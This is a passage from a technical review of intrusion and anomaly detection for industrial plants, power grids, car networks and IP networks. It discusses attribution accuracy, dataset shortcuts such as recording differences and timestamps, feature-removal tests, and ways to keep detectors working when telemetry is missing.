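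More elaborate methods, such as SHAP and LEMNA, estimate how changes to the inputs affect the model's output. When Fung and colleagues applied LEMNA to the convolutional network at the time of the alarm, the manipulated channel ranked on average about a quarter of the way down the list of channels. With an input window that began exactly when the attack did, it ranked about a ninth of the way down. Operators don't know when an attack began, so the second result is partly a best case.

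Accuracy also depends on what the intruder changes and by how much. Small manipulations were harder to trace than large ones. Ranking by prediction error worked better for sensors than for actuators. The more elaborate methods did best on actuators with continuous settings and worst on those with a few fixed states, such as open and closed. A weighted average of three methods outperformed each alone.

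Modelling each channel separately doesn't guarantee accurate attribution. Fung and colleagues tested two detectors that work this way, and one ranked the correct channel first in only 8% of cases, the other in 18%. The rate check may have done better because it responds to sudden jumps, which usually occur in the falsified reading, while the rest of the plant reacts gradually. Fung and colleagues also included WADI and the chemical plant, so the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable.

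Fung and colleagues asked seven people who worked with industrial control systems how useful a list of five suspect channels would be. Respondents rated the list 4.1 out of 5 if it omitted the manipulated channel 10% of the time, and 1.6 if it did so 50% of the time. When channels were ranked by prediction error, the convolutional network's top five omitted the manipulated channel 43% of the time.

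Newer methods still miss many manipulated devices. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), the top three channels included every manipulated device in 13 of 36 SWaT attacks, only some of them in nine, and none in 14. Locating the right part of the plant may be easier than identifying the device. In *ShaTS* (2025), a method that scores groups of inputs did not rank a manipulated stage 5 valve among its top two devices, but it correctly ranked stage 5 first, while ordinary SHAP identified stage 1.

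Even perfect attribution wouldn't show which sensors a detector needs. In the AIT504 attack, reactions elsewhere in the plant triggered the alarm, so removing the manipulated sensor would probably leave the alarm unchanged. Removing the channels that recorded those reactions might prevent it. To find out, a tester has to remove each signal in turn and run the same attack through the detector again.

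## Telling attack evidence from accidents of the dataset

A detector can get much worse when it loses a signal that has nothing to do with attacks. Suppose a plant records normal operation in March and stages its attacks in April. The date separates the two perfectly, so a detector trained with it will rely on it, and its performance will drop sharply when the date is removed, even though the date isn't evidence of an attack. Most shortcuts like this are less obvious, and a removal test alone can't identify them, because removing real evidence of an attack produces the same drop.

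### Two recordings of one reactor

The data in *ProvICS* (Shibbir and Tosh, 2026) have this kind of layout. They come from a test rig in which a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, acts as the PLC for a simulated chemical reactor. Shibbir and Tosh recorded 48 hours of normal operation and, in a separate run, 22 hours with four attack campaigns, which together contain 32 labelled attack events. One campaign was fast and noisy, one was slow and stealthy, one sabotaged the controller's program, and one combined several methods and left altered control logic behind.

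Shibbir and Tosh trained anomaly detectors on the normal run. The activity-log detector found 24 of the 32 events, the Modbus detector 22 and the physical detector 17. Adding the three scores together found all 32, with a false-positive rate of 1.40%. That rate comes from the normal run, while every attack is in the other run, so any difference between the runs could help a detector, whether or not the difference is related to attacks. With that limitation, the figures suggest that the physical view is the one a plant could most easily do without.

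Ozbek and colleagues checked whether the normal and attack runs differ even before the first labelled attack. They trained an Isolation Forest, which scores a point by how few random splits separate it from the rest, on the first 70% of the normal run. Then they compared its scores on the remaining 30% with its scores on the pre-attack part of the attack run. If the runs were alike, the AUC would be about 0.5. It was between 0.763 and 0.786 for the physical view, and between 0.944 and 0.998 for the three cyber views (the two sets of logs and the Modbus messages).

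They also trained classifiers to tell the two runs apart without using timestamps or addresses. The classifiers reached an AUC of 1.000 on each cyber view. Removing any one family of features barely changed the result, so deleting a column or two would not fix the problem.

The reactor may have been in a different state in the two runs. Ozbek and colleagues tried to pair windows with similar physical readings, but at every window length at least seven of the 22 variables still differed too much. So they can't say how much of the difference between the runs comes from the plant's state and how much from the computers or the recording equipment.

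### One set of attacks, two backgrounds

The normal windows in an AUC can come from either run. Ozbek and colleagues calculated a cross-recording AUC with normal windows from the separate normal run, and a same-recording AUC with windows from the attack run that were at least five minutes from any labelled attack. The trained detector, its scores and the attack windows were identical in both, so the gap between the two results comes entirely from the background:

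gap = AUC_cross − AUC_same

| View | Gap, 5-second windows | Gap, 60-second windows |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory computer's logs | 0.439 | 0.411 |
| Controller's logs | 0.538 | 0.395 |
| Modbus messages | 0.463 | 0.417 |
| Three cyber views combined | 0.540 | 0.390 |
| Physical process | 0.174 | 0.159 |

Since an AUC can't exceed 1, a gap of 0.54 means the same-recording AUC was at most 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. With five-second windows, the combined cyber score could not distinguish the attacks from the rest of the attack run.

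The ranking of the views also reversed. Modbus was the strongest single view at all four window lengths against the separate normal run, but the physical view was the strongest against background from the same run. A tester who made only the first comparison might have advised the plant to drop the physical view. The smart-grid comparison of views may have the same problem. However, the released Modbus records lack the register values, which puts that view at a disadvantage.

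To check that the gap responds to the right thing, Ozbek and colleagues generated artificial scores with a fixed attack effect and made the two recordings increasingly different. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean cross-recording AUC rose from 0.760 to 0.983, while the same-recording AUC stayed at 0.760 to 0.761. A simple model reproduces these numbers. Suppose that scores vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, that an attack adds d to the score, and that the attack recording adds λ to everything in it. Then

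AUC_cross = Φ((d + λ)/√2)

AUC_same = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 1, the same-recording AUC is 0.760 whatever λ is. The cross-recording AUC is 0.760 when λ is 0 and 0.983 when λ is 2.

### Attacks that leave traces behind

The same-recording AUC can also be too low. Ozbek and colleagues caution that its background may contain lingering effects of earlier attacks, which the labels don't cover. If such effects raise the background score by c, the model above gives

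AUC_same = Φ((d − c)/√2)

When d and c are both 1, the AUC is 0.5, even though the detector is responding to real consequences of an attack. This could happen with ProvICS, because the altered control logic in the fourth campaign kept driving the reactor into unsafe conditions after the attacker withdrew.

Widening the excluded period around each attack from five to 15 minutes changed the median gaps by less than 0.009. This is evidence against short after-effects, but it can't rule out effects that last for hours. The check on the quiet opening of the attack run is stronger evidence because no labelled attack had happened yet. Ozbek and colleagues leave comparing the attack windows with that quiet opening to later work. That comparison would help settle the matter, because the gap should mostly disappear in it if after-effects are the main cause.

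They also tested whether high scores coincide with the attacks by moving the labelled attack times to random places in the recording 2,000 times. With 60-second windows, the physical view's average score was higher at the true times than in any of the random schedules. For the combined cyber score, about 19% of the random schedules matched or exceeded the true one. This supports the new ranking, although a score that stays high throughout a campaign can also pass the test.

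Although the physical view was the strongest, adding its score to the cyber scores did not give Ozbek and colleagues a usable alarm. The same-recording AUC improved, but the detector was in alarm for 93% to 95% of the windows without a labelled attack, even though its threshold was set to flag 1.4% of the normal run. With 60-second windows it raised 1.3 alarms on average, and the longest lasted 3.8 hours. It found 96% of the events under Shibbir and Tosh's rule, which counts any overlap with an alarm as a detection, but 12% if each alarm can count for only one event. The two studies used different detectors, so this doesn't refute Shibbir and Tosh's original 32 out of 32. But a false-positive rate from the normal run alone can't rule out that long alarms overlapping many events produced that result too.

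Other plant datasets need their own checks. On HAI, Ozbek and colleagues found gaps between −0.064 and 0.066 in 12 comparisons, and for two of the four attack files the sign depended on which normal recording they used. SWaT's normal operation changes between the training and test recordings. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) measured this change in each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, found large differences in many features, and proposed using the statistic to select features.

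*Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) argues that such a filter can remove too much, because it also discards physical readings that a neural network can predict well. For example, a tank's level may be higher than before but still follow from the flows in and out. The filter also needs the test recording, which operators don't have when they train the detector.

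### A procedure for suspect features

A shift between recordings is therefore a reason to investigate a feature, not to delete it at once. A fuller procedure is:

1. Fit a rule with a single threshold to each feature alone and score it on held-out data. Flag any feature with a very high score, such as an F1 above 0.90.
2. Work out how each flagged feature gets its value, and whether an attack elsewhere would change it in the same way.
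3. Group the features that could share a cause, such as those that depend on the sender's operating system.
4. Retrain the detector without each group and without each combination of groups.
5. Test every version on another recording and, if the features match, on another dataset. Record recall for each type of attack as well as the false-positive rate.
6. Choose the feature set on one outside dataset and report its performance on a different one.

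The first step is inconclusive by itself, because good evidence also scores highly when tested alone. It can also miss shortcuts that work only in combination. The fourth step removes the suspect features and retrains the detector to find out what it would learn without them.

Two studies from September 2026 report results from such tests. Both use general network traffic, not data from a physical plant, so they are more useful as examples of the method than as predictions of results for a water plant.

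### Three feature sets on two networks

In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) used two datasets from different institutions, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Both use the same features to describe network flows, each of which summarizes one exchange between two machines. The researchers dropped port numbers and a query number, scored the remaining 38 features one at a time, and came to suspect three groups of features.

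The first group was time to live, a counter that starts at a default set by the sending machine's operating system and drops by one at each network hop. In UNSW-NB15, normal traffic and attacks came from different machines, so the counter can indicate which machine sent the traffic rather than whether it is an attack. The second group was four packet-length features, and the third was TCP flags and two TCP window sizes, which describe how much data a machine is ready to receive.

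They trained XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 and removed the groups in turn:

| Features left | F1, same network | F1, other network | Attacks missed on other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36, without time to live | 0.9972 | 0.0488 | 96.6% |
| 32, also without packet lengths | 0.9972 | 0.0282 | 98.5% |
| 29, also without TCP flags and window sizes | 0.9966 | 0.8116 | 12.9% |

The score on the same network barely changed, so it gave no sign that two of the three versions would miss nearly every attack elsewhere. For the same reason, the tiny change Tolay measured after retraining without the Number feature doesn't show whether Number is a shortcut.

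Removing the packet lengths made transfer slightly worse. Atif and Ali suggest that these features reflect both the recording environment and real differences between attacks and normal traffic, but they didn't test this. They ran only three of the seven possible combinations of removals for the three feature groups. Removing time to live and the TCP features while keeping the packet lengths would test their explanation directly, and the resulting detector might transfer better than any version they tried.

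The F1 of 0.81 is also less impressive than it looks. The 29-feature detector flagged 27% of the other network's normal traffic as attacks. Atif and Ali chose this feature set because it did best on that network, so testing on a third network would give a fairer score. When they trained a detector with the same 29 features on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested it on UNSW-NB15, it had an F1 of 0.07 and caught only 3.9% of attacks.

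They think this may be because most attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 involve high volumes of traffic, while those in UNSW-NB15 are quieter. If so, the difference between the attacks explains the failure without a shortcut, because a feature that is good evidence of a flood is of little use on a dataset without floods.

Plant data raise the same difficulty. *Between Zeros and Ones* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks are characterised by frozen readings in SWaT, repetition in WADI, and sustained drift and oscillation in HAI. A feature that responds to frozen readings could therefore transfer badly to HAI and still be useful at SWaT. Plants also have different sensors, so a second recording of the same plant may be the only practical comparison.

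### Addresses, ports and dates

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, studied 3.6 million flows from a testbed of internet-connected devices. The 75 features in their full set include device addresses, port numbers, details of protocols and applications, and 55 measures of behaviour such as packet sizes and timing. They trained four kinds of model on four feature sets and kept whole capture sessions out of training. The scores are macro-F1 in per cent, averaged over three random splits:

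| Features | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 88.36 | 89.11 | 88.66 | 89.86 |
| Without addresses (69) | 88.07 | 89.09 | 88.65 | 89.33 |
| Behaviour only (55) | 92.58 | 92.59 | 92.55 | 90.62 |
| Behaviour and timestamps (61) | 99.28 | 97.37 | 84.07 | 90.62 |

The timestamps are a clear shortcut because the testbed's operators recorded each type of attack on different days. A decision tree can isolate those days and predict attacks only on them. With timestamps, LightGBM's recall on ARP spoofing, in which an attacker redirects local traffic through another machine, rose from 36% to 99.5%. This gain would vanish in service, because future attacks will have later dates. Holding out whole sessions didn't reveal the problem, since those sessions came from the same periods as the training data. The linear model gained nothing because its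 attack score can only rise or fall steadily with the date, so it can't isolate particular days.

Removing the addresses alone changed the scores little, even though 99.5% of the attack flows outside ARP spoofing came from one machine. Scores rose only when Roy and Minu also removed the ports and the protocol and application details. They conclude that these fields make models overfit to the testbed. That may be right, but three of the models gained about four points, which is less than the standard deviation of roughly eight points across splits. Comparing the scores split by split would show whether the gain is consistent.

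Removing features also reduced detection of DNS beaconing, in which an infected device keeps in touch with its controller through ordinary-looking requests for internet addresses. The averages don't show this drop. Three of the four models found 27.8% of these flows with all 75 features, but none of the models found any with behaviour alone. Roy and Minu attribute the 27.8% to memorising the attacker's address, but the behaviour-only set also lacks ports and protocol details, which might be real evidence of beaconing. Recall for the 69-feature version would help to separate the two explanations, but they don't report it.

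When Roy and Minu split individual flows at random, LightGBM's attack recall on the 69-feature set rose from 79.7% to 93.7%, while its macro-F1 stayed at about 88%. The model also raised more false alarms. In a checklist for future studies, they recommend holding out whole captures, removing addresses and timestamps, using several seeds and kinds of model, and reporting recall for every attack type.

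### Unseen identifiers on a car's network

Every message on a car's CAN bus carries an identifier, and a given car normally uses a fixed set of them. Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant (2026), in *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks*, start with a rule that involves no learning and raises an alarm when an identifier is new, one identifier dominates the traffic or a byte stays constant. On Car-Hacking, a popular dataset from a Hyundai Sonata, this rule has an F1 above 0.99 for every attack. In ROAD, another car dataset, attackers reuse identifiers from normal traffic, so checking for new ones doesn't help.

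Hegde and colleagues therefore built a detector that compares each identifier with its own past. It computes 14 statistics from recent messages, such as the time between them and the variety of their bytes, and standardizes each one:

r = (x − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that statistic for the same identifier in normal traffic. On Car-Hacking, F1 rose from 0 with the raw statistics to 0.99 for false engine-speed messages and 0.95 for false gear messages. On the ROAD attacks that targeted particular signals, recall was at least 99.7%, with false-positive rates of 2% to 5%.

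The same detector caught only 1% of a flood of messages with a new identifier. An identifier that never occurred in normal traffic has no history, so the software substitutes averages over all identifiers. Adding statistics for the whole bus raised F1 on the flood from 0.02 to 0.50, but with false-positive rates of 24% to 67%. The simple rule detects this flood almost perfectly. A new identifier is therefore excellent evidence of a careless attacker, but it gives detectors a shortcut in a test meant to measure how well they catch careful ones.

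Moving a trained detector to another car is too harsh a test for this kind of feature. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of normal traffic, the detector flagged all of it in every transfer between datasets. Even between the Sonata and a Kia Soul, which share 22 identifiers, it flagged 25% to 47%. When Hegde and colleagues recalibrated the detector on the new car's normal traffic, F1 recovered to 0.66–0.88 on all but one dataset.

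Koltai and colleagues avoid this problem by training each method afresh on normal traffic from each dataset. Their results show whether a method works in many cars, not whether one trained detector does. These are balanced accuracies in per cent, the average of recall and the share of normal traffic correctly passed, for three of their five methods:

| Dataset | Rules linking messages | Order of identifiers | One-class support vector machine |
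|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Hacking | 98.8 | 82.8 | 98.3 |
| DAGA | 67.6 | 99.8 | 56.6 |
| ROAD | 57.8 | 55.6 | 96.5 |
| Opel Astra | 50.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 |
| Renault Clio | 90.0 | 71.0 | 87.2 |

Random guessing scores 50. Each method did well on the data from its original publication, but the ranking changed across datasets. The Opel and Renault recordings contain identical attacks, so Koltai and colleagues attribute the differences in results between them to the cars' normal traffic. For methods that output a score, they chose the threshold with the best F1, so those results are upper limits.

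Car-Hacking has a recording problem similar to that of ProvICS. Its attacks took place while the car was stationary, but its normal traffic comes from driving. A detector could therefore do well by recognising that the car is stationary. Testing it on normal traffic from a stationary car would show whether it does this.

Koltai and colleagues describe their evaluation as a test of false messages, but they also report results for suspension attacks, which silence a control unit. The best F1 among the three methods was 13.5% for suspension, compared with 94.2% for flooding.

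### When removing a shortcut makes a detector worse

Removing a shortcut usually lowers the benchmark score, because the shortcut works on the benchmark's data, but it may improve detection in service. The size of the drop is a poor guide to the size of the improvement. Removing timestamps lowered LightGBM's score by almost seven points. In Atif and Ali's test, removing the last group of features lowered the benchmark score by only 0.0006 and raised F1 on the other network from 0.03 to 0.81.

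Removing spurious features can also make detection in service worse. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) cites two known reasons: the remaining features may be too noisy or incomplete, and the removal procedure may damage them. It adds a third for models with more parameters than their training data can determine. Such a model can fit the data perfectly in many ways, and removing a feature changes which of these fits training produces.

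Suppose the correct output is 2a + 2b, but b was always 0 during training. A third feature, s = a + b, has no effect of its own on the correct output. If training picks the weights that fit the data with the smallest sum of squares, the model with s gives a weight of 1 to a and 1 to s. The model without s gives 2 to a and 0 to b. In a new case with a = 0 and b = 1, the correct output is 2. The first model returns 1 and the second returns 0, so removing s doubles the error from 1 to 2.

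If the correct output had been 2a − 2b, the answer in the new case would be −2, and removing s would reduce the error from 3 to 2. The training data would be the same under either rule because b never varied, so testing on similar data cannot distinguish the two rules. Only cases in which b varies can distinguish them, which is why the procedure ends with outside data.

When a feature is both evidence of an attack and a shortcut for the learned detector, engineers can put it in a separate check and train the detector without it. A car, for example, could have an alarm for unknown identifiers alongside a learned detector of unusual behaviour, and a tester could score the two separately.

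Missing data call for a similar decision. Ozbek and colleagues excluded indicators of data availability from their detectors' inputs, so the detectors couldn't use them to recognise a recording by its gaps. But an intruder who blocks a signal also leaves a gap, and a detector without these indicators may miss it. Including them would reveal the gap, but the detector could then use them as a shortcut if gaps and attacks always coincide in the data.

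## Building detectors that work with incomplete data

The easiest defence to add is a separate alarm for missing telemetry, which reports gaps in the data without making them an input to the learned detector. The other defences take more effort. They involve training the detector differently, adding more detectors or calling in a person, and most of them work only for the kinds of data loss that their designers expected.

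### An alarm for missing telemetry

The alarm needs a clock, a list of the reports that each device should send, and the measurement time of every reading. It goes off when a device's newest reading is older than a set limit. Because a clock triggers it, it works even when no packets arrive, unlike the packet-triggered detectors that Mitra and colleagues tested. Using measurement time rather than arrival time also lets the alarm catch held values and late reports. Traffic counts can serve the same purpose. Hoque and colleagues used counts over two-minute windows to detect blocked reports.

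This assumes that devices report on a schedule. A device that reports only when a value changes also needs to send a heartbeat, a short message at regular intervals. One alarm per controller is better than one per channel, because losing SWaT's stage 5 controller would otherwise set off 13 alarms at once.

The alarm doesn't change the learned detector, so recall on complete data stays the same, but ordinary network trouble causes false alarms. The alarm fails when an intruder replaces readings instead of blocking them, or forges their timestamps. Even when it works, operators learn only that a device has stopped reporting, and they still need a way to detect an attack while its readings are missing.

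### A separate model for each likely outage

Engineers can apply retrained removal in practice by training a spare detector for each outage they expect, leaving out the signals that would be missing. When the telemetry alarm identifies the outage, the software switches to the matching detector, which has its own threshold. Six spares would cover the loss of any one SWaT controller, and 63 would cover every combination.

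The original detector keeps running while all signals are present, so performance on complete data doesn't change. But maintenance takes more work, because engineers have to retrain and retest seven detectors instead of one whenever the process changes.

Spare models depend on engineers correctly predicting which signals fail together. If a faulty link drops half of a controller's messages, neither the original detector nor the spare fits the data, and the software may keep switching between them. An intruder can also exploit this switching by silencing the controller whose loss activates the weakest spare.

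The single-sensor checks of Wolsing and colleagues are a cheaper alternative, because they keep working without a missing sensor and need no spares.

### Dropping signals during training

Instead of training many detectors, engineers can train one on data with random gaps, so that it learns not to depend on any single signal. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* tested this on earthquake records, fibre-optic measurements from a borehole and machine vibration. These are events, not attacks. In each training window, every one of the eight channels had a 20% chance of becoming zero, and at least one always stayed. The scores are AUC:

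| Detector | All channels | Four missing | Seven missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant network, ordinary training | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 |
| Redundant network, signal dropout | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 |
| Plain convolutional network, signal dropout | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 |
| Temporal convolutional network, signal dropout | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 |
| Small transformer, signal dropout | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 |

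The redundant network has eight parallel branches and three output stages, but two much simpler networks handled missing channels at least as well. Neither simple network was compared with a version trained without dropout, so it isn't clear how much dropout contributed to their robustness.

Dropout barely helped the redundant network when seven channels were missing, partly because a single channel contains little information and partly because training almost never covered this case. Each channel had a 20% chance of being dropped, so about one window in 22 lost exactly four channels, while about one in 12,000 lost seven.

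If training drops each SWaT channel independently with 20% probability, the chance that all 11 channels of the stage 2 controller disappear together is about one in 50 million. The detector would have almost no training examples in which that whole controller is missing. If whole controllers fail in practice, engineers should drop whole controllers during training.

Dropout did not measurably reduce performance on complete data in that study, but the task was so easy that every detector was nearly perfect. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, used harder tasks. Their models estimate quantities that are difficult to measure directly, such as a tyre's temperature or a battery's remaining charge. On nine datasets, they compared a transformer trained on random subsets of its input channels with the same transformer trained in the ordinary way.

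When one channel failed and the software replaced its readings with their training mean, the dropout transformer's error rose by only 3.4%. But its error on intact data was 27% higher than the ordinary transformer's, so it would give the better estimate during the failure only if the ordinary transformer's error rose by more than 31%.

Across ten kinds of undetected fault, including drift, noise and frozen readings, the version with dropout had about 10% higher error than the version without it. Its error rose less, by 48% compared with 72%, but it started from a higher error. XGBoost had no special training, and its error was about a quarter lower than the dropout version's. Only one channel failed at a time in these tests, so they don't cover the loss of a controller.

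Engineers can also drop whole views (types of input) during training. *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026) describes a classifier for engine faults in heavy vehicles that uses text, sensor data and diagnostic codes. With ordinary training, it didn't consistently beat a classifier that used only the text, because it relied on the strongest view and treated the others as noise. The remedy was to drop each view with a probability of 20%, always keeping at least one. All three views are then present in only about half of the training batches, so the classifier has to learn from the weaker ones too.

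Papers that mention masking don't always test detectors on missing data. *DKD-KAN* (Alikhani, 2026) hid random parts of the SWaT and WADI data during training to make a small detector more robust, but it didn't test the detector with missing inputs. Its F1 scores of 95.45% and 98.45% are for complete inputs.

### Training against the worst deletion

Random dropout prepares a detector for average losses. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, prepared a classifier for the worst loss of k features. They started from a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features and classifies by the sign of the total. Let yᵢ be +1 if row i is an attack and −1 if it is normal. Training then solves

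min over w of ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max over Sᵢ of [1 − yᵢ · Σⱼ∉Sᵢ wⱼxᵢⱼ]₊

Here Sᵢ is any set of k features deleted from row i, and [ ]₊ replaces a negative number with zero. The first term keeps the weights w small, and C sets how heavily errors count. The outer minimum chooses the weights that minimize the whole expression when each row loses the features whose deletion causes the largest error, which the inner maximum identifies.

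For a linear classifier, the worst deletion is easy to find. It removes the k features with the largest values of yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, which contribute most to the correct answer.

Suppose three features all equal 1 during an attack. Weights of 2, 0.2 and 0.2 give a total of 2.4, and so do three weights of 0.8. Deleting the most useful feature leaves 0.4 with the uneven weights and 1.6 with the even ones. The loss is then 0.6 for the uneven weights and zero for the even ones, so training tends to spread the weight across features.

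Globerson and Roweis turned the problem into a quadratic program that standard software can solve. The program has roughly n·d variables for n rows and d features, while an ordinary support vector machine has n + d. For 1,000 rows of 51 channels, that means about 51,000 variables instead of 1,051. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* uses linear programming for a similar problem and includes an online learning version.

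A robust classifier and an ordinary one were trained on 50 images of each handwritten digit, then tested on images with up to 150 of their 784 pixels deleted at random. The robust classifier's error rose more slowly as more pixels were deleted. On a public collection of spam, the robust classifier did better even with no words deleted, possibly because the ordinary one had overfitted the small training set.

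These tests don't measure how much accuracy a robust classifier loses on complete data. For each number of deleted pixels, Globerson and Roweis chose k using separate images with the same number deleted. Plant operators have to choose k before they know what will fail, and the detector then uses that k even when no data is missing.

The objective is also more pessimistic than an outage because it allows a different deletion for every row, whereas a failed controller removes the same signals from all rows. Globerson and Roweis considered using one deletion for the whole dataset, but found this practical only when there are few possible sets to check. Six controllers give only six sets, so training a linear classifier against the worst controller failure should be quite feasible. It should also be much closer to what the plant needs than protection against the loss of any 11 channels.

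The method still needs labelled attacks, which most plants lack. It also assumes that a deleted value becomes zero, so it does not protect against a held value. If losses are random, training for the worst case can make results worse, as *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* found in digit classification.

### Adding an availability mask

A detector that receives an availability mask can learn to treat a missing reading differently from a real zero. An anomaly detector can also use the mask m when it calculates its score:

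s = Σᵢ mᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / Σᵢ mᵢ

A missing channel then adds no error of its own, though in an autoencoder its fill value can still distort the other estimates.

The threshold also needs adjusting when channels are missing, because an average over fewer channels varies more. If SWaT's 51 standardized errors were independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 1.52 would give a false-positive rate of 1%. With 11 channels missing, the same threshold would give a rate of about 1.9%.

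A mask depends on software that can identify which readings are missing. It fails when it marks stale or falsified readings as present, and when gaps occur in combinations that training didn't include. The detector can also learn to use the mask as a shortcut.

In *AdaptoNet*, Elias, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built a mask into a detector of power-line outages. They simulated an attack in which an intruder blocks all measurements from one region of a grid and disconnects a line inside it. They used four standard test grids with 30, 39, 57 and 118 buses. The original detector is a convolutional network that reads the voltage and phase angle at every bus and outputs the status of every line.

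With complete data, the model's F1 was between 89% and 99%. Elias and colleagues then blocked the 10% of buses closest to a chosen bus and replaced the missing values with zeros. F1 fell below 12% on every grid and to 0.6% on the largest, about the same as picking a line at random.

AdaptoNet leaves the original network frozen and adds a second module:

x = F(z)

y = O(A(I(z, m)), x)

F is the frozen network, z contains the measurements with zeros in the gaps, and m is the mask. I combines the measurements with the mask, A is the second module, and O merges the outputs of A and F to give the line statuses y. The second module starts as a copy of the frozen network and then trains only on data with blocked regions.

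| Grid | F1, 10% blocked | Precision / recall | F1, 20% blocked | Precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | 87.2% | 83.9% / 94.3% | 85.2% | 85.3% / 87.6% |
| 39 buses | 88.4% | 91.8% / 88.2% | 87.3% | 90.1% / 85.9% |
| 57 buses | 87.8% | 87.5% / 90.9% | 84.5% | 79.3% / 92.0% |
| 118 buses | 92.5% | 89.2% / 96.8% | 81.2% | 73.6% / 93.4% |

Most regions scored above 95%, but a few lowered the averages. In one region of the 39-bus grid, F1 was about 52% because neighbouring lines produce nearly identical voltages when they fail.

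### How much AdaptoNet recovered, and why

F1 rose from under 12% to about 90% even though the blocked measurements were never restored, so the measurements outside the region must still contain considerable evidence about which line failed. This suggests that much of the collapse came from the zeros and from running the network on data unlike its training data, and less from lost information. A large test-time loss with a small loss after retraining shows the same pattern.

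But the second module had an easier task than the original network. Elias and colleagues trained it separately for each region, using only outages inside that region. The original network had to consider every line in the grid, up to 177 after exclusions, while the second module had between 3 and 20 candidates. Once an outage has occurred, a random guess among those candidates is right 5% to 33% of the time. The recovered scores are far higher, so the smaller number of candidates probably explains some of the gain but can't explain all of it.

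The module also receives the correct mask. Elias and colleagues assume that operators can infer it from which reports fail to arrive. This is reasonable for a complete block but much less so for delayed or replayed data. The researchers also chose a separate alarm threshold for each region, and they describe the results as an upper bound for a system with a single threshold.

The test did not include an outage elsewhere in the grid. If a region lost its data through an ordinary fault and a line failed outside that region, the module's training would not have covered the situation. The module might report no outage, or identify a line in the wrong place.

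Elias and colleagues argue that adding a mask to a single network would force it to learn the grid's physics and the effects of the attack together, and that the two might interfere. They don't test this, so their results don't show whether a plain network, retrained on the same blocked data with the same mask, would have done as well.

During an attack, the frozen network receives the same zeros that made it fail, so its output may not reliably indicate the state of the grid. The mask may also contribute little to the recovery. If each second module trains on one blocked region, its mask never changes, and a constant input can't help a network distinguish one example from another.

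In that respect AdaptoNet, as tested, resembles a set of spare models, and its results support that less demanding option at least as well as they support masks. Each module took about 8 to 17 minutes to train. Training one for a region around every bus of the largest grid would take about 33 hours.

A useful follow-up would test four detectors on the same outages: the original network with a better method of filling in missing values, a plain network retrained with zeros in place of missing values, the same retrained network with a mask marking which values are missing, and AdaptoNet. It should also test AdaptoNet on complete data, since the 89% to 99% range is for the original network only.

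### Late fusion of separate detectors

In late fusion, each view has its own detector, and the software combines their scores or alarms. A missing network feed can't corrupt the physical detector because the two share no inputs. The approach assumes that views fail separately, but in many plants one blocked link can remove both.

The effect of losing a view depends on how the detectors' scores are combined. Suppose three detectors, one for each view, produce independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm sounds when their sum exceeds 3.8. The false-positive rate is 1.4%. If one view disappears and its score becomes zero, the rate falls to about 0.36%, but the other two scores must now exceed 3.8 on their own to set off the alarm. A plant that adds scores therefore needs a separate threshold for each combination of available views.

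An OR rule, which raises an alarm when any detector exceeds its own threshold, avoids this problem because the remaining thresholds still apply. On complete reactor data, Shibbir and Tosh found 29 of the 32 attack events with this rule and all 32 by adding the scores. The OR rule had a slightly lower false-positive rate, 1.31% against 1.40%. The counts come from the comparison between recordings that Ozbek and colleagues criticised, so they are weak evidence of how the rules would perform at another plant. Neither rule was tested with a view missing.

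Doppalapudi (2025), in *Hierarchical Multi-Modal Threat Intelligence Fusion Without Aligned Data*, did test missing views, though for office networks. The detector combines network traffic with text, mainly email, and has separate paths for cases in which one of them is absent:

| Available data | Combined detector, accuracy | Detector for that view alone |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic and text | 88.7% | – |
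| Traffic only | 84.9% | 83.4% |
| Text only | 77.8% | 76.2% |
| Random 50% missing | 85.8% | – |

With one view missing, the combined detector was only about 1.5 percentage points better than a simple detector for the remaining view. The single-view scores vary by 1.1 to 1.8 points, so the advantage may be due to chance. Doppalapudi also had to pair traffic and text events from unrelated datasets by time and type, so the gain from combining them is hard to generalize to real attacks.

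Late fusion takes more work to set up than a single detector. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (2026) notes that each detector being fused needs enough training data and its own tuning. A survey of drone security, *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026), describes a more elaborate design in which cyber, physical and camera-based detectors output uncertainty estimates along with their scores, so the fusion step can give less weight to unreliable detectors.

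No rule for combining scores can recover evidence that exists only in the relationship between views. For example, a valve command may look normal in the network data while the valve's lack of movement looks normal in the physical data. Only a detector that reads both can detect that the valve did not move when commanded.

### Abstaining and calling a person

Sometimes too little data remains for any detector to produce a useful result. The software should then report that it can't monitor part of the plant and request a manual check, instead of displaying "normal".

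In *Don't Just Impute, Detect*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill gaps in computer-server data while preserving signs of trouble, with 40% of each window missing. The model raised F1 by 0.356 with all 38 channels, by 0.217 with 12, and by 0.050 with three, the last gain being too small to distinguish from chance. The model could use other channels to preserve a partly recorded anomaly, but Park and colleagues note that a moment nobody recorded can't be recovered even in principle.

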